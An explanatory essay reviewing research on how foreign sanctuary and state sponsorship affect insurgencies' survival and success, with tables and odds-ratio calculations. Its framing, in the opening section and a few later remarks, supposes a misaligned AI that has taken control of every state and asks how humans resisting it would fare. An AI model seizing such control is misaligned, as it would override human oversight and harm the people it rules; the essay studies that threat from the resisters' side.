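# Foreign sanctuary, outside support and the survival of insurgencies

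## What do a foreign refuge and a foreign sponsor give an insurgency?

An insurgency is a sustained armed campaign by an organised group against a government or occupier with stronger conventional forces. Many insurgents have fought from bases in a neighbouring country, with money and weapons from foreign governments. Afghans fighting the Soviet army in the 1980s had camps in Pakistan and billions of dollars from the United States. The question here is how far such help explains which insurgencies survive and which win.

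Suppose a misaligned AI, one with goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests, came to control every state and territory. People resisting it would have no foreign territory to escape to and no foreign government to arm them. Whether they would be far weaker than past insurgents depends on whether foreign help causes insurgencies to succeed or only accompanies success, and on what could replace that help.

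### Terms

The counterinsurgent is the government or occupying power that fights an insurgency. Definitions differ on where insurgency ends and other kinds of violence begin. *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements* (Byman, Chalk and colleagues, 2001), a study for the American research institute RAND, takes its definition from a CIA pamphlet that stresses the wish to control territory. This definition excludes criminal gangs, pro-government vigilantes and groups that rely almost entirely on terrorism, but includes Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, which used terrorism among many other methods.

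An insurgency survives as long as it can still fight, and it wins if it takes power, gains independence or forces a major political change. A refuge might keep a group alive for decades without bringing it any nearer to winning, so evidence about survival is not necessarily evidence about victory. *How Insurgencies End* (2010), a RAND study by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki, sorts 89 cases into government losses, government victories, mixed results such as negotiated settlements, and cases that were inconclusive or still going on. A decided case is one that either side clearly won.

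Sanctuary is territory across a border where insurgents can rest, train and organise out of the counterinsurgent's normal reach. A sponsor is a foreign state that gives them money, arms, training, territory or troops. The same state often provides both sanctuary and sponsorship, but Libya armed the Provisional IRA without sharing a border with the United Kingdom, and Lebanon housed Palestinian groups for years mostly because its government was too weak to expel them.

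### What an armed group has to keep replacing

Insurgents constantly have to replace people and supplies. Soldiers kill some fighters, police arrest others, and many desert or get tired. Commanders die or go to prison. Insurgents also need a steady supply of ammunition, cash and information about where the enemy is.

Insurgencies mostly have to recruit replacement fighters at home. Byman and colleagues rate foreign volunteers as a minor help and think a movement that relies on them is in trouble, since failure to recruit locally usually points to bad leadership or an unattractive cause. Refugees differ from foreign volunteers because they are the movement's own people living abroad. The Kosovo Liberation Army, which fought Serbian rule, recruited far more easily after Serbia's ethnic cleansing drove people from their homes in 1999.

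A base abroad gives an insurgency's leaders a place to meet and a better chance of staying alive and out of prison. A sponsor can also provide organisers and instructors, as Iran did when its Revolutionary Guards trained Hezbollah's first, poorly armed recruits. This help matters most at the beginning. The most successful insurgents tend to train their own people after that, and Hezbollah became more effective as it took over its own affairs.

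A sponsor's weapons matter less than one might expect. Libya gave the IRA hundreds of rifles and handguns and more than 2,500 kilograms of the explosive Semtex in the mid-1980s. But rebels can often steal or buy small arms, and guerrillas in El Salvador captured them from the army, bought them on the black market and bartered for them abroad. A sponsor's arms matter more when the opposing army guards its depots and borders well, or when rebels need something local dealers don't stock.

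Money buys most of the other things on the list, and it also pays bribes and supports prisoners' families. Iran gave Hezbollah an estimated $100 million or more a year, which supported its fighters and paid for a large network of social services that won it supporters.

Insurgents often give their sponsors information, since local fighters usually know more than any foreign government does. A separatist group in the Indian state of Assam, for example, reportedly told Pakistan's intelligence service about Indian troop movements. In Kashmir, however, Pakistani tactical intelligence seems to have made militants noticeably more capable.

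A refuge also gives insurgents rest, which is hard to find in a country full of hostile soldiers. To see its value over a season, suppose a band of forty has its base in a village two days' walk beyond the border. When the snow clears from the passes, they cross, attack a police post and take its rifles, losing two dead and four wounded. For the next two days the army has the advantage, with its helicopters and radios. Then the band reaches the border and the army stops. The wounded go to a clinic. Two young men from a refugee camp replace the dead, and an officer of the host state hands over ammunition and teaches someone to use a mortar. Some weeks later the band goes back, when it chooses. Without the border, the army would keep following, the wounded would slow the band down, and the army would choose when to fight next.

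The band is invented, but Byman and colleagues report a similar pattern among Kashmiri militants, who often stayed in Pakistan until the weather and local politics suited a crossing.

A sponsor can also argue for the rebels at the United Nations and press other states to refuse arms to their enemy. In rare cases it sends its own army. Laurent Kabila was an obscure guerrilla leader in Zaire until 1996, when Rwandan and Ugandan troops joined his war. He became president within months.

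Byman and colleagues rank four kinds of help as critical: safe haven, money, political backing and direct military intervention. Training and weapons come next, with fighters, intelligence, organisational help and inspiration at the bottom. The ranking is a judgement from case histories, which the researchers checked with regional experts, and other analysts could reasonably order the list differently. They call safe havens essential to any guerrilla movement's success "whether inside the country where the insurgents operate or across international boundaries". Their strongest claim is therefore that guerrillas need a refuge to succeed, which does not show that the refuge must be foreign.

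### Why a border protects rebels

*Rebels Without Borders*, by the political scientist Idean Salehyan (2009), gives the fullest account of how a border helps rebels. Salehyan finds that more than half of the insurgencies since 1945 had sanctuaries abroad at some point. He argues that almost every country contains people with reason to revolt, but most stay quiet because they would risk prison, torture and death. To start a war, they need somewhere to organise where the state cannot reach them. Mountains or a city's underground may be enough, but foreign territory can also protect them, because a modern state's power to coerce stops, in law and usually in practice, at its border. Rebels can cross that border, recruiting on one side and fighting on the other.

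Salehyan (2010), in *Transnational Insurgencies and the Escalation of Regional Conflict*, works through what this does to a counterinsurgent's ordinary method, which is to clear an area of rebels, hold it, and win over the people who live there:

- Clearing requires force, and force across a border violates the neighbour's sovereignty and may start a war with it.
- Clearing also requires intelligence, and the state has few informants abroad, cannot patrol there and may not know the language or customs.
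- Holding territory and winning people over require governing them, which no state can do on somebody else's land. Even a successful raid on a foreign camp leaves nothing in place to stop the rebels from coming back.

The point applies to strong states as well as weak ones, which is what makes it more than a remark about bad government.

Foreign bases also make peace talks harder. A government cannot easily judge the strength of an army that trains abroad, so the two sides may disagree about what the rebels could win by fighting on. Nor can it check that fighters in foreign camps have disarmed. The host state also has its own interests in the settlement. Salehyan's *Transnational Rebels* tested the argument on civil conflicts from 1951 to 1999 and found that they lasted longer when rebels had external bases. This is little evidence about whether such bases help rebels win.

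Armies do cross borders to fight rebels. Rwanda invaded its far larger neighbour, Zaire (later the Democratic Republic of the Congo), twice, largely to get at Hutu rebels there, and Israel has repeatedly struck at armed groups in Lebanon. Salehyan lists 41 pairings of a rebel group's home state and host state in the 1990s and 2000s. The two states' armed forces threatened or fought each other in 24 of them, and the states cooperated against the rebels in only six. This weakens the claim that a border stops armies, but not the claim that crossing one is risky. The risk depends a good deal on the host. Strong states tended to attack weak hosts, but when Burmese troops crossed into Thailand in pursuit of rebels, Thailand fired back and sealed the frontier.

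### Willing hosts, unwilling hosts and refuge at home

A sanctuary is voluntary when the host state allows it, and involuntary when the host is too weak to prevent it. A willing host usually has a quarrel with the neighboring country the rebels are fighting, and provides arms as well as land. An unwilling host provides only land, but it doesn't give the rebels orders. The counterinsurgent can threaten or pay off a government that chooses to shelter rebels, but gains little by pressing one that could not evict them. Some hosts fall in between. Thailand mostly ignored the Karen rebels from Myanmar on its soil, neither backing them nor driving them out.

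An internal refuge lies inside the contested country, in mountains, forest or a dense city. Shining Path, a Maoist movement in Peru, used both mountains and jungle. The army can legally enter such places, so the protection depends on the terrain and on residents not informing on the insurgents.

Outsiders other than states also help insurgencies. The table compiles judgements by Byman and colleagues on 74 insurgencies active between 1991 and 2000. Each heading gives the number of insurgencies that received significant help from that source, and many had more than one source.

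| Kind of help | States (44) | Emigrant communities (19) | Refugees (21) | Others, such as religious groups, aid agencies and other rebels (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuge | Main source | Little or none | Camps, if the host permits them or cannot control them | Relief camps, by accident |
| Money | Often large, but may stop suddenly | Probably the largest source by 2001, and steadier | Seldom | Rich donors and religious charities |
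| Diplomatic backing | Main source | Occasional lobbying of the country they live in | Little or none | Publicity from human rights groups |
| Arms | Main source | Rarely | Seldom | Sometimes, from other rebels |
| Training | Main source | Rarely | Little or none | Sometimes, from other rebels |
| Fighters | Regular troops, rarely but with great effect | Few | Main outside source | Volunteers, seldom many |
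| Information | Sometimes, seldom decisive | Rarely | Little or none | Rarely |

Only states offer insurgents nearly every kind of support, and Kashmir suggests how much that can matter. The Jammu and Kashmir Liberation Front, which wanted independence, had plenty of support among Kashmiris abroad. It still lost ground to Islamist groups that seemed less popular with emigrants but had camps, weapons and training from Pakistan. However, 30 of the 74 insurgencies had no significant state support, and the 44 that did may have attracted it because they already looked promising. That would make any correlation between state support and success misleading, a problem known as a selection effect.

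### What sponsorship costs

Salehyan (2010), in *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, counts 134 of 285 rebel groups since 1945 with an explicit or widely accepted foreign patron, and another 30 with an alleged one. He treats the relationship as a principal–agent problem, in which one party hires another to do a job but cannot fully control how it is done. The state avoids using its own army but gives up some control over the war. Rebels gain resources but lose some freedom to decide what they are fighting for, which is presumably why some refuse. Salehyan, Kristian Gleditsch and David Cunningham, in *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups*, treat support as depending on both a sponsor willing to offer help and a group willing to accept the conditions.

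Those conditions can be ruinous. During its war with Iraq in the 1980s, Iran pushed the Iraqi Shia exiles it sheltered into disastrous operations. In 1991, when defeat in the Gulf War had weakened Saddam Hussein's government and the exiles had their best chance, Iran offered them little support because it did not want to give the Americans a reason to stay. Kabila's patrons, Rwanda and Uganda, went further and backed a new rebellion against him once he stopped serving their interests. Byman and colleagues think it would have succeeded if Angola and Zimbabwe had not sent troops to save him.

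Foreign refuge and support can also harm an insurgency in less dramatic ways. Exile can cut a movement off from the people it claims to represent, and a comfortable exile can make it less fit to fight. Byman and colleagues blame the Palestine Liberation Organization's poor showing against Israel on its easy years in Lebanon. Foreign funding makes it easier for governments to treat rebels as traitors and to punish civilians accordingly. Even good weapons can make an insurgency less effective. Afghan fighters with foreign mortars and rockets took to shelling Soviet positions from a distance, which kept them safer but often achieved little and replaced attacks that might have taken ground.

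A sponsor may not need its rebels to win. Xiaoyan Qiu's *State Support for Rebels and Interstate Bargaining* uses a formal model to argue that states back rebels mainly to gain leverage over a rival by draining its resources, which would explain why so many recipients are too weak to win. If that is right, sponsors should stop helping once the two governments settle their dispute. In 1999, for example, Eritrea and Sudan each agreed to stop supporting the other's rebels as part of restoring diplomatic relations.

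Mao Zedong held that guerrilla war could not last without base areas, but he meant areas inside China. In his 1938 essay on strategy in the guerrilla war against Japan, he describes them as the guerrillas' equivalent of a regular army's rear. Guerrillas must create these areas by defeating local enemy forces and organising the population.

Che Guevara had a bad experience of relying on a foreign rear base. In 1965 he led a Cuban force that fought beside rebels in the eastern Congo and drew its supplies across Lake Tanganyika from Tanzania. That autumn Tanzania asked Cuba to end its help, and the Cubans left by the end of November. In his memoir of the campaign, Guevara harshly criticized Congolese leaders who spent the war in foreign capitals. He had also urged African movements to train their recruits in combat rather than abroad. Gérard Chaliand, a later writer on guerrilla war whom Byman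 and colleagues quote, likewise advised any serious movement to "rely mainly on its own resources".

Mao and Guevara mostly agree, since both wanted insurgents to control their own base. But China was so large that Japan could never garrison all of it. Rebels in a small, flat, well-policed state have no such territory, so they may have to accept a foreign host and its conditions.

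## How strongly do sanctuary and foreign support predict insurgent success?

Several researchers have compared insurgencies from past decades to see whether those with foreign bases or sponsors won more often. Two large studies find a strong link between foreign help and victory. Another finds no link, and a fourth finds one for powerful sponsors but not for sanctuary.

### Eighty-nine insurgencies

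The simplest numbers come from Connable and Libicki's RAND study. The researchers answered a standard set of questions about each insurgency, using their own judgement where the record was unclear. Two of their coding choices affect the results. They counted a host that merely tolerated rebels as willing, just like one that trained and armed them. Their sanctuary categories also seem to cover only foreign territory, so a group with a mountain stronghold at home and a group with nowhere to hide can both come under "no sanctuary".

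Every insurgency appears twice in the table below, once under sanctuary and once under support.

| Foreign help | Insurgents won | Insurgents lost | Mixed result | Still going on | Insurgents' share of decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary sanctuary | 20 | 12 | 10 | 4 | 63% |
| Involuntary sanctuary | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| No sanctuary | 3 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 19% |
| State support | 21 | 11 | 12 | 8 | 66% |
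| Support from non-state groups only | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 44% |
| No support | 1 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 8% |

The last column divides wins by decided cases. With voluntary sanctuary that is 20 / (20 + 12) = 62.5%, and with no sanctuary it is 3 / (3 + 13) = 18.75%. Statisticians often compare two groups like these with an odds ratio, which takes three steps:

- With voluntary sanctuary, the odds of winning (wins divided by losses) were 20 / 12 ≈ 1.67.
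- With no sanctuary, the odds were 3 / 13 ≈ 0.23.
- The ratio between them is 1.67 / 0.23 ≈ 7.2.

The odds of victory were about seven times as high for insurgents with a willing host, but their probability of victory was only a little over three times as high (62.5% against 18.75%).

This ratio is imprecise because there are so few cases. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that would fit the data, runs from about 1.7 to about 31. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the link could be anywhere from modest to very large.

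The ratio for state support is larger but less reliable. Comparing state support with no support gives (21 / 11) / (1 / 12), or about 23, but that depends on a single victory by an unsupported group. If the researchers had judged one of the 12 unsupported losers to be a winner, the ratio would have been 10.5. People resisting a globally dominant AI could have no foreign backer, so the unsupported groups are the most relevant to their prospects, and only 13 of those cases were decided.

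Anyone quoting the study should use its tables, because its text gives different figures. In the text, insurgents with sanctuary won 23 of 52 "clearly decided" conflicts. The 23 wins are correct if one combines voluntary and involuntary sanctuary, but the 52 conflicts include 14 with mixed results. Excluding those leaves 38 decided conflicts and raises the insurgents' share of wins from 44% to 61%. Insurgents without sanctuary won 3 of 22 conflicts in the text, but 3 of 16 in the table, or 3 of 21 if mixed results are included. Those without outside support won 3 of 18 in the text, but 1 of 13 in the table, or 1 of 17 with mixed results. Another passage gives the same single win as the table.

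RAND's summary of the study concludes that sanctuary improves insurgents' chances only if the host offers it voluntarily. The counts are not strong enough to support that "only". Insurgents with an unwilling host won three of six decided cases, which is about average for the whole set, and that seems to be the basis for the conclusion. But the average includes insurgents who had willing hosts. Insurgents with an unwilling host did much better than those with no sanctuary, though six cases are too few to distinguish them from either that group or the group with willing hosts.

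Connable and Libicki suspect that sanctuary is mostly a sign of wider help from the host, and that the refuge itself matters less. That would help explain the involuntary cases, since five of the 14 insurgencies with an unwilling host had no outside support and three more had very little. But they counted outcomes for one factor at a time, so their results can't settle the question. When they applied those results to the Taliban in 2009, they could list several apparent advantages, including a willing host and a poor, rural country, but couldn't tell which mattered most. RAND's summary calls the findings "correlative and not necessarily causative", and that applies even to the starkest of them, the poor record of insurgents whose state sponsors pulled out.

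### Holding other things equal

In *Rage Against the Machines*, Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson (2009) examine why governments became less likely to defeat insurgents after the First World War. Governments had won about four in five of these wars before then, but afterwards great powers won only 40% and other states 33%. Lyall and Wilson attribute the decline to mechanised armies, whose soldiers live on isolated bases, travel in vehicles and learn little about the people around them. They include foreign help for insurgents as a rival explanation, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its importance.

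Lyall and Wilson's data cover 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005. They included only wars in which the rebels fought as guerrillas and there were at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 on each side. They left out wars that were unresolved at the start of 2006 and scored each of the others as a win, a draw or a loss for the government. A draw means that the government gave in to some but not all of the insurgents' demands. For foreign help, they gave one point for material aid and one for sanctuary in a neighbouring country, so each insurgency scored 0, 1 or 2.

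They then used ordered logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor shifts the odds of a better or worse result while the other factors stay the same. The other factors included the army's mechanisation, the type of government, national power, whether the government was a foreign occupier, and rough terrain, which made no clear difference. Between 1918 and 2005, insurgents with both kinds of help cut the government's chance of winning by an estimated 87% compared with insurgents who had neither. For wars since 1945, the estimate is 68%. The margins of error for both estimates extend past 100%, which is impossible for a fall in a probability, so the percentages are only rough.

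The regression coefficients are easier to compare with RAND's counts. For wars since 1945, each point of foreign help lowers the log of the government's odds of a better result by 0.57. Full foreign help is two points, and e^−1.14 ≈ 0.32, so it cuts the government's odds to about a third and roughly triples the insurgents' odds. For 1918 to 2005, the coefficient is −0.81, so full help makes the insurgents' odds about five times as high.

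This is probably the best evidence that foreign help is associated with government defeat, because the link holds after the obvious controls are added. It doesn't isolate the effect of sanctuary, because a group that has only camps gets the same score as one that has only money.

### Where the link weakens or disappears

Seth Jones, a political scientist then at RAND, studied 181 insurgencies since the Second World War for the book *Waging Insurgent Warfare*. According to RAND's *New Book Provides a Timely Guide to Understanding Insurgency Warfare* (2016), Jones found that insurgents were most likely to lose when they brutalised civilians on a large scale and got no support from great powers. This finding combines two conditions, so it doesn't show how much the lack of great-power support mattered by itself. In an interview with Manea (2017), *Lessons from Insurgent Warfare*, Jones reported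 no strong statistical correlation between having a sanctuary and winning or losing. Jones thought sanctuary in Pakistan was helping the Taliban, but did not count sanctuary among the main factors in general.

Both results can be true because great-power support and sanctuary are different. A superpower can send money and advanced weapons for years, while a neighbour may be poor and offer only land. However, RAND's *Improving U.S. Counterinsurgency Operations*, which draws on 90 insurgencies since 1945, names external support "including sanctuary" as one of the two main factors linked with success. The other is popular support for the government. Governments with strong popular support won two-thirds of completed insurgencies, and the rest won less than a third. Because this study, like Lyall and Wilson's, combines sanctuary with other foreign help, aid rather than sanctuary could account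 for most of the link.

The clearest dissent comes from Christopher Lawrence, director of the Dupuy Institute, which analyses historical military data. His *Third-Party Insurgencies* sorts 83 conflicts since the Second World War by how much outside support the insurgents had. The last row of this table is calculated from his counts.

| Outcome | Primarily indigenous | Some outside support | Considerable outside support | Not applicable | Total |
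|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterinsurgent won | 11 | 20 | 9 | 2 | 42 |
| No clear winner | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Insurgents won | 7 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 23 | 44 | 14 | 2 | 83 |
| Insurgents' share of decided cases | 39% | 47% | 36% | – | 42% |

Lawrence's statistical test found no correlation between outside support and insurgent success. Insurgents with considerable support lost slightly more often than those who relied mainly on themselves, but with 14 cases in one group and 23 in the other, the difference means very little. The test still found no correlation after peacekeeping operations and interventions were dropped, leaving 62 clear insurgencies, or when it covered only the 36 insurgencies against foreign forces. Lawrence adds that a sponsor may only want to disrupt a rival or force concessions from it, which fits Qiu's argument that states back rebels for bargaining leverage.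 Parente's *The Impact of External Support on Intrastate Conflict* (2015) also found that external support in general had a negligible effect on outcomes, using data based on the Uppsala conflict records, a widely used Swedish list of armed conflicts.

### Supplies from anywhere

*Paths to Victory* (2013), by Christopher Paul and three colleagues at RAND, examines the 71 insurgencies that ended worldwide between 1944 and 2010 to find what the winning governments had done. Among other things, they cut the insurgents' "tangible support". An earlier version with 30 cases, summarised in RAND's *Keys to Successful Counterinsurgency Campaigns Explored* (2010), defines this as the ability to obtain and replace people, equipment, money, intelligence and sanctuary. Popular support and tangible support usually went together, because popular insurgents could get what they needed. When the two favoured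 different sides, the side favoured by tangible support won.

Governments with foreign troops fighting for them did no better than others. They won 14 of 28 cases, according to The Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context*, and those that won still had to reduce the insurgents' tangible support.

Tangible support includes foreign help, but also food from villagers, contributions from rich emigrants and rifles sold by corrupt quartermasters. The finding is therefore much stronger evidence that insurgents lose when their supplies stop than that those supplies must come from a foreign state. On this reading, insurgents with no possible foreign sponsor could still succeed if they found enough supplies at home.

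### Winning and lasting

The link with foreign bases is much clearer in Salehyan's dissertation, which examines how long the fighting lasted rather than who won, the outcome used in all of the studies above. Salehyan used news archives and conflict histories to classify the rebels in each civil conflict on the Uppsala list as making no, limited or extensive use of foreign territory. The test covers 1,007 years of conflict, counting each country's years separately. It estimates the chance that a conflict would continue into the next year, allowing for the country's population, income, political system and ethnic make-up and how long the war had already lasted.

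In a typical case, the chance of another year of war was 77% with no foreign bases, 89% with limited use of them and 95% with extensive use. The differences look small, but they compound. If the yearly chance never changed, the chance of ten more years of war would be:

- 0.77^10 ≈ 7% with no foreign bases
- 0.89^10 ≈ 31% with limited use
- 0.95^10 ≈ 60% with extensive use

The real figures would be somewhat higher, because Salehyan also finds that wars become harder to end as they get older.

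The type of host country also seems to affect how long wars last. Wars lasted longer when their refugees were living in a country that was a rival of the home government. When the refugees were in a neighbouring country with its own civil war, the effect was small and inconsistent. Salehyan had expected weak neighbours to prolong wars, and suggests the effect was small because governments can raid camps in a collapsing state, or station troops along its border, without much objection from the host.

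RAND's counts fit less neatly with the idea that sanctuary prolongs wars. When Connable and Libicki finished their study, 8 of the 29 insurgencies without sanctuary were still going on, compared with 4 of the 46 with a willing host. But the counts do not account for when each war began, which also affects whether it was still going on. Salehyan's test follows conflicts from year to year, so it is better evidence on duration.

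Insurgencies that last longer do not seem more likely to win. Connable and Libicki found that the median insurgency lasted ten years, and that governments' chances improved slightly with time. Insurgents won 26 of the 54 decided cases, but only three of the ten that ran for 20 years or more. The Tamil Tigers had fought for decades and held their own territory before the Sri Lankan army destroyed them in 2009. A foreign base could therefore raise insurgents' odds of surviving another year while barely changing their odds of eventually winning, which would explain why Jones found little effect from sanctuary and Salehyan found a large one.

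Money and weapons also seem to prolong wars. Sawyer, Cunningham and Reed (2017), in *The Role of External Support in Civil War Termination*, argue that the reason is uncertainty. A government that knows how strong the rebels are can work out what settlement to offer them. Foreign money makes this harder because the government cannot see whether the rebels are spending it on rifles, bribes or something else. It may overrate its own chances and keep fighting. Their statistical tests support this argument, showing that wars were less likely to end when the rebels received money and guns from abroad. According to Peace Science Digest's *External Support and Civil War Termination*, a war in which rebels had foreign funding was less than half as likely to end as one in which they had other kinds of support. Wars in which foreign troops fought for the rebels were shorter, as Kabila's quick victory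 in Zaire would suggest.

Sawyer and colleagues count foreign bases as a kind of support, and they report that kinds other than money and arms either lacked the effect that money and arms had or had the opposite one. This seems to conflict with Salehyan's finding on bases. The difference may arise because Salehyan's test does not measure money or weapons separately. Hosts often provide these along with land, so the apparent effect of bases may be the effect of the aid. Connable and Libicki suspect that sanctuary is linked to victory largely because it is a sign of other help, and the same could then be true of duration.

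### Why the counts disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers treat wars that neither side clearly won. RAND's odds ratios above leave out these mixed results, but negotiated settlements often give insurgents a share of power or regional autonomy, which many of them would count as success. Counting mixed results as insurgent successes lowers the odds ratio for voluntary sanctuary from 7.2 to (30 / 12) / (8 / 13), or about 4.1, and the ratio for state support from 23 to about 7. Lyall and Wilson's figure of about three for wars since 1945 comes from a method that accounts for draws, so it is closer to RAND's than it first seems.

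The two studies also categorise support differently. RAND records whether a state gave support, and 52 of its 89 insurgencies qualify. Lawrence grades the amount of support and puts only 14 of 83 in the top group. RAND's category can therefore include both minor help from a neighbour and billions in aid from a superpower, while Lawrence's "primarily indigenous" group could include insurgents who had some foreign help but mostly relied on themselves. That may be why seven of Lawrence's 18 decided "indigenous" insurgencies won, compared with only one of RAND's 13 unsupported ones. The two studies may also have classified some wars differently or covered different wars.

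Small samples explain the rest of the disagreement. Lawrence's counts give an odds ratio of about 0.9 for insurgencies with considerable support compared with primarily indigenous ones, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 3.7. RAND's interval for voluntary sanctuary starts at 1.7. The two ratios measure somewhat different things, so the comparison is rough, but a true ratio of two or three would not clearly contradict either study. It would also be close to what Lyall and Wilson found for the same period.

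Taken together, the studies point to a moderate link between foreign help and victory, and to a weaker one for sanctuary alone.

A single label for a whole war also hides changes during it. An insurgency that had a generous sponsor for eight years and none in the ninth may be recorded as "supported" and "lost", which makes foreign help look useless even though losing it may have decided the war. *Civil War Termination* (2013) covers 119 finished civil conflicts, and in a random sample of 30 of them, the arrival or loss of foreign support for one side was a common cause of the ending.

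Finally, some insurgencies never enter the data. Lyall and Wilson admit that their list of nineteenth-century wars is surely incomplete, especially where a government wiped out the rebels and their society. Their threshold of 1,000 battle deaths also excludes any rising that the police crushed within a month. If groups without foreign help are more likely to collapse early, the unsupported insurgencies in these tables are unusually hardy, and the average unsupported group did worse than the tables imply.

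## Do sponsors make insurgencies strong, or choose strong ones?

Foreign states choose which insurgents to help and when to stop helping them. Those choices can create a link between foreign help and victory even if the help does nothing, and they can also hide a real benefit. There are four ways this might happen:

- Sponsors may pick groups that are already capable, which is the selection effect described earlier.
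- Sponsors may desert groups that are losing. It would then look as if losing a sponsor causes defeat, when in fact approaching defeat drives the sponsor away. This is reverse causation.
- Sponsors may back weak groups to harass a rival, as Qiu's argument about leverage implies. Suppose help raises such groups' chance of winning from 10% to 30%, and stronger groups with no sponsor also win 30% of the time. A count would find no difference, although the help tripled the weak groups' chances.
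- Aid to rebels may prompt another state to aid the government. If the two cancel out, rebels with a sponsor will win no more often than rebels without one, even though they might have done far worse if only the government had got help.

Foreign support looks more effective than it is when sponsors choose strong groups or abandon losing ones, and less effective than it is when they back weak groups or when their support provokes aid to the government.

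### Insurgents whose sponsors left

RAND counts 52 insurgencies that had state support, and that support ended in 20 of them. The bottom row of this table combines insurgents with no outside support and those supported only by non-state groups.

| State support | Insurgents won | Insurgents lost | Mixed result | Still going on | Insurgents' share of decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasted | 19 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 86% |
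| Ended | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 20% |
| Never had any | 5 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 23% |

Insurgents who lost their sponsor did about as badly as insurgents who never had one. At least two very different stories fit these figures.

One possible explanation is that withdrawal causes defeat. On this account, all 32 of the state-backed insurgencies that ended decisively were equally promising, and sponsors quit ten of them for reasons unrelated to their prospects. If so, losing the sponsor cut the chance of winning from 86% to 20%, and those ten would have won eight or nine wars instead of two if they had kept their sponsors.

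In the other story, 21 of the 32 insurgencies would have won and 11 would have lost with or without support. Sponsors could see how each war was going, so they abandoned eight of the 11 losers and only two of the 21 winners. The table is the same, but the ten abandoned groups would still have won only two wars if they had kept their sponsors.

Both explanations could be partly true, but reverse causation is harder to believe as the whole explanation, because it requires that nearly all eight abandoned losers were already beaten when their sponsors left. If only four were, and we set those aside, insurgents who lost a sponsor still won only two wars out of six. To find out, we would need to know when and why each sponsor left, which RAND's counts do not record.

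The longer a war lasts, the more chances a sponsor has to lose interest and withdraw its support, and insurgents in RAND's data did slightly worse in long wars. Some link between withdrawal and defeat would therefore appear even if neither caused the other.

RAND's main example of unreliable sponsorship is UNITA, the Angolan movement that Jonas Savimbi led from the 1960s until his death in 2002. At least a dozen foreign governments helped it. China trained Savimbi and 11 of his men and sent a few weapons, but by 1967 UNITA's main backer was Egypt, which also sent little. RAND thinks full Chinese backing in the mid-1960s would probably have let UNITA overtake its Angolan rivals. That may be right, but UNITA reportedly carried out less than 5% of attacks on Portuguese forces in 1970, so a sponsor had good reason to back another group. RAND also says China switched between insurgent groups as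 their fortunes changed, as sponsors would if they chose groups that were already succeeding. RAND concedes that trying to prove that inadequate support was the main cause of a defeat "may be an exercise in futility".

### Which rebels attract sponsors

In 2011 Salehyan, Gleditsch and Cunningham studied which rebel groups get foreign support, and found that moderately strong groups were the most likely to receive it. Very weak groups have little to offer a sponsor, and very strong ones don't need help enough to accept a sponsor's conditions. Support was also more likely if the rebels had sympathisers abroad, such as members of the same ethnic group, or if the government they were fighting had an international rival or was getting foreign help.

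This makes it hard to compare rebels who have sponsors with rebels who don't. Those without sponsors include hopeless groups and also some of the most formidable, so the comparison could overstate or understate how much sponsors help. If weak groups are much more common than formidable ones, as they presumably are, it would overstate it.

Sponsors seem to consider a group's military results before backing it. Rubin and Malone (2024), in *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War*, point out that the American victory at Saratoga was a turning point in France's decision to help the American Revolution. When the Carter administration was considering which Afghan groups to back, its analysts favoured those with a record of military success. But sponsors sometimes help build a group from almost nothing. Rhodesia's white government helped to create Renamo, a rebel movement in neighbouring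 Mozambique, to punish Mozambique for supporting rebels in Rhodesia.

Sponsors also have a reason not to simply back winners. In *Civil War Termination*, the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin ask why a state would pay to bring rebels to power if they would get there without its help. A sensible sponsor would look for rebels who could win with help but would lose without it. The help would then make a difference to the groups that got it, but might do little for a group that no sponsor wanted.

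### Adding the small groups

Most datasets, including Lyall and Wilson's, leave out groups that stayed small. Rubin and Malone used the Armed Groups Dataset, which covers groups active between 1970 and 2012 and includes many small ones. Their main sample has 1,274 conflicts, each between one armed group and one government.

They counted a conflict as a civil war if an organised group fought the government and at least 25 people died in battle in a single year. Most groups never reached that threshold. They counted a group as sponsored if a foreign state ever willingly gave it money, weapons, training, territory or political backing. Sanctuary counted only if the host meant to provide it, and foreign troops did not count as sponsorship.

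| | Fought a civil war | Did not | Total | Share that fought a civil war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had a state sponsor | 169 | 159 | 328 | 52% |
| Had no state sponsor | 91 | 855 | 946 | 10% |

Groups with a sponsor were about five times as likely to fight a civil war as groups without one. Rubin and Malone asked whether sponsorship explains the gap or whether the groups already differed.

Insurgent groups were more likely to get outside support if they recruited people with combat experience, had a political wing, formed among refugees or shared an ethnic tie with a neighbouring state or a major power. Support was also more likely in poorer regions, and when the government they were fighting was in a military dispute with another state. The region's wealth and those disputes were the most useful predictors of support.

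Then they built three models to predict which groups would fight a civil war. One used only the traits of the group and its neighbourhood, another used only sponsorship, and the last used both. They fitted the models to 1,082 conflicts and tested them on the rest, to guard against models that work only on the cases used to build them. Each model's score is the probability that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen group that fought a civil war than to a randomly chosen group that didn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

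- Sponsorship alone scored 0.72.
- Traits alone scored 0.897.
- Traits and sponsorship together scored 0.921.

Rubin and Malone conclude that sponsorship adds little once a group's traits are known. They think cutting off foreign support is unlikely to prevent civil wars, though it may delay them or make them less deadly.

The test is biased towards this conclusion because the traits in the model are the ones that attract sponsors. Suppose that sponsors always chose groups with combat veterans, and that only the sponsors' money turned these small groups into armies. The presence of veterans would still predict civil war almost perfectly, and adding sponsorship to the model would hardly improve the prediction. Sponsorship could therefore have a large effect even if including it makes the model only slightly more accurate.

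Rubin and Malone's own figures also suggest that sponsorship adds more information than they acknowledge. Adding sponsorship to the traits lowered the model's deviance, a standard measure of how badly a model fits, by 90.6 points, from 782.5 to 691.9. Adding a useless variable usually lowers deviance by about one point, and by more than 3.8 points only one time in 20. They describe the improvement as not significant, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

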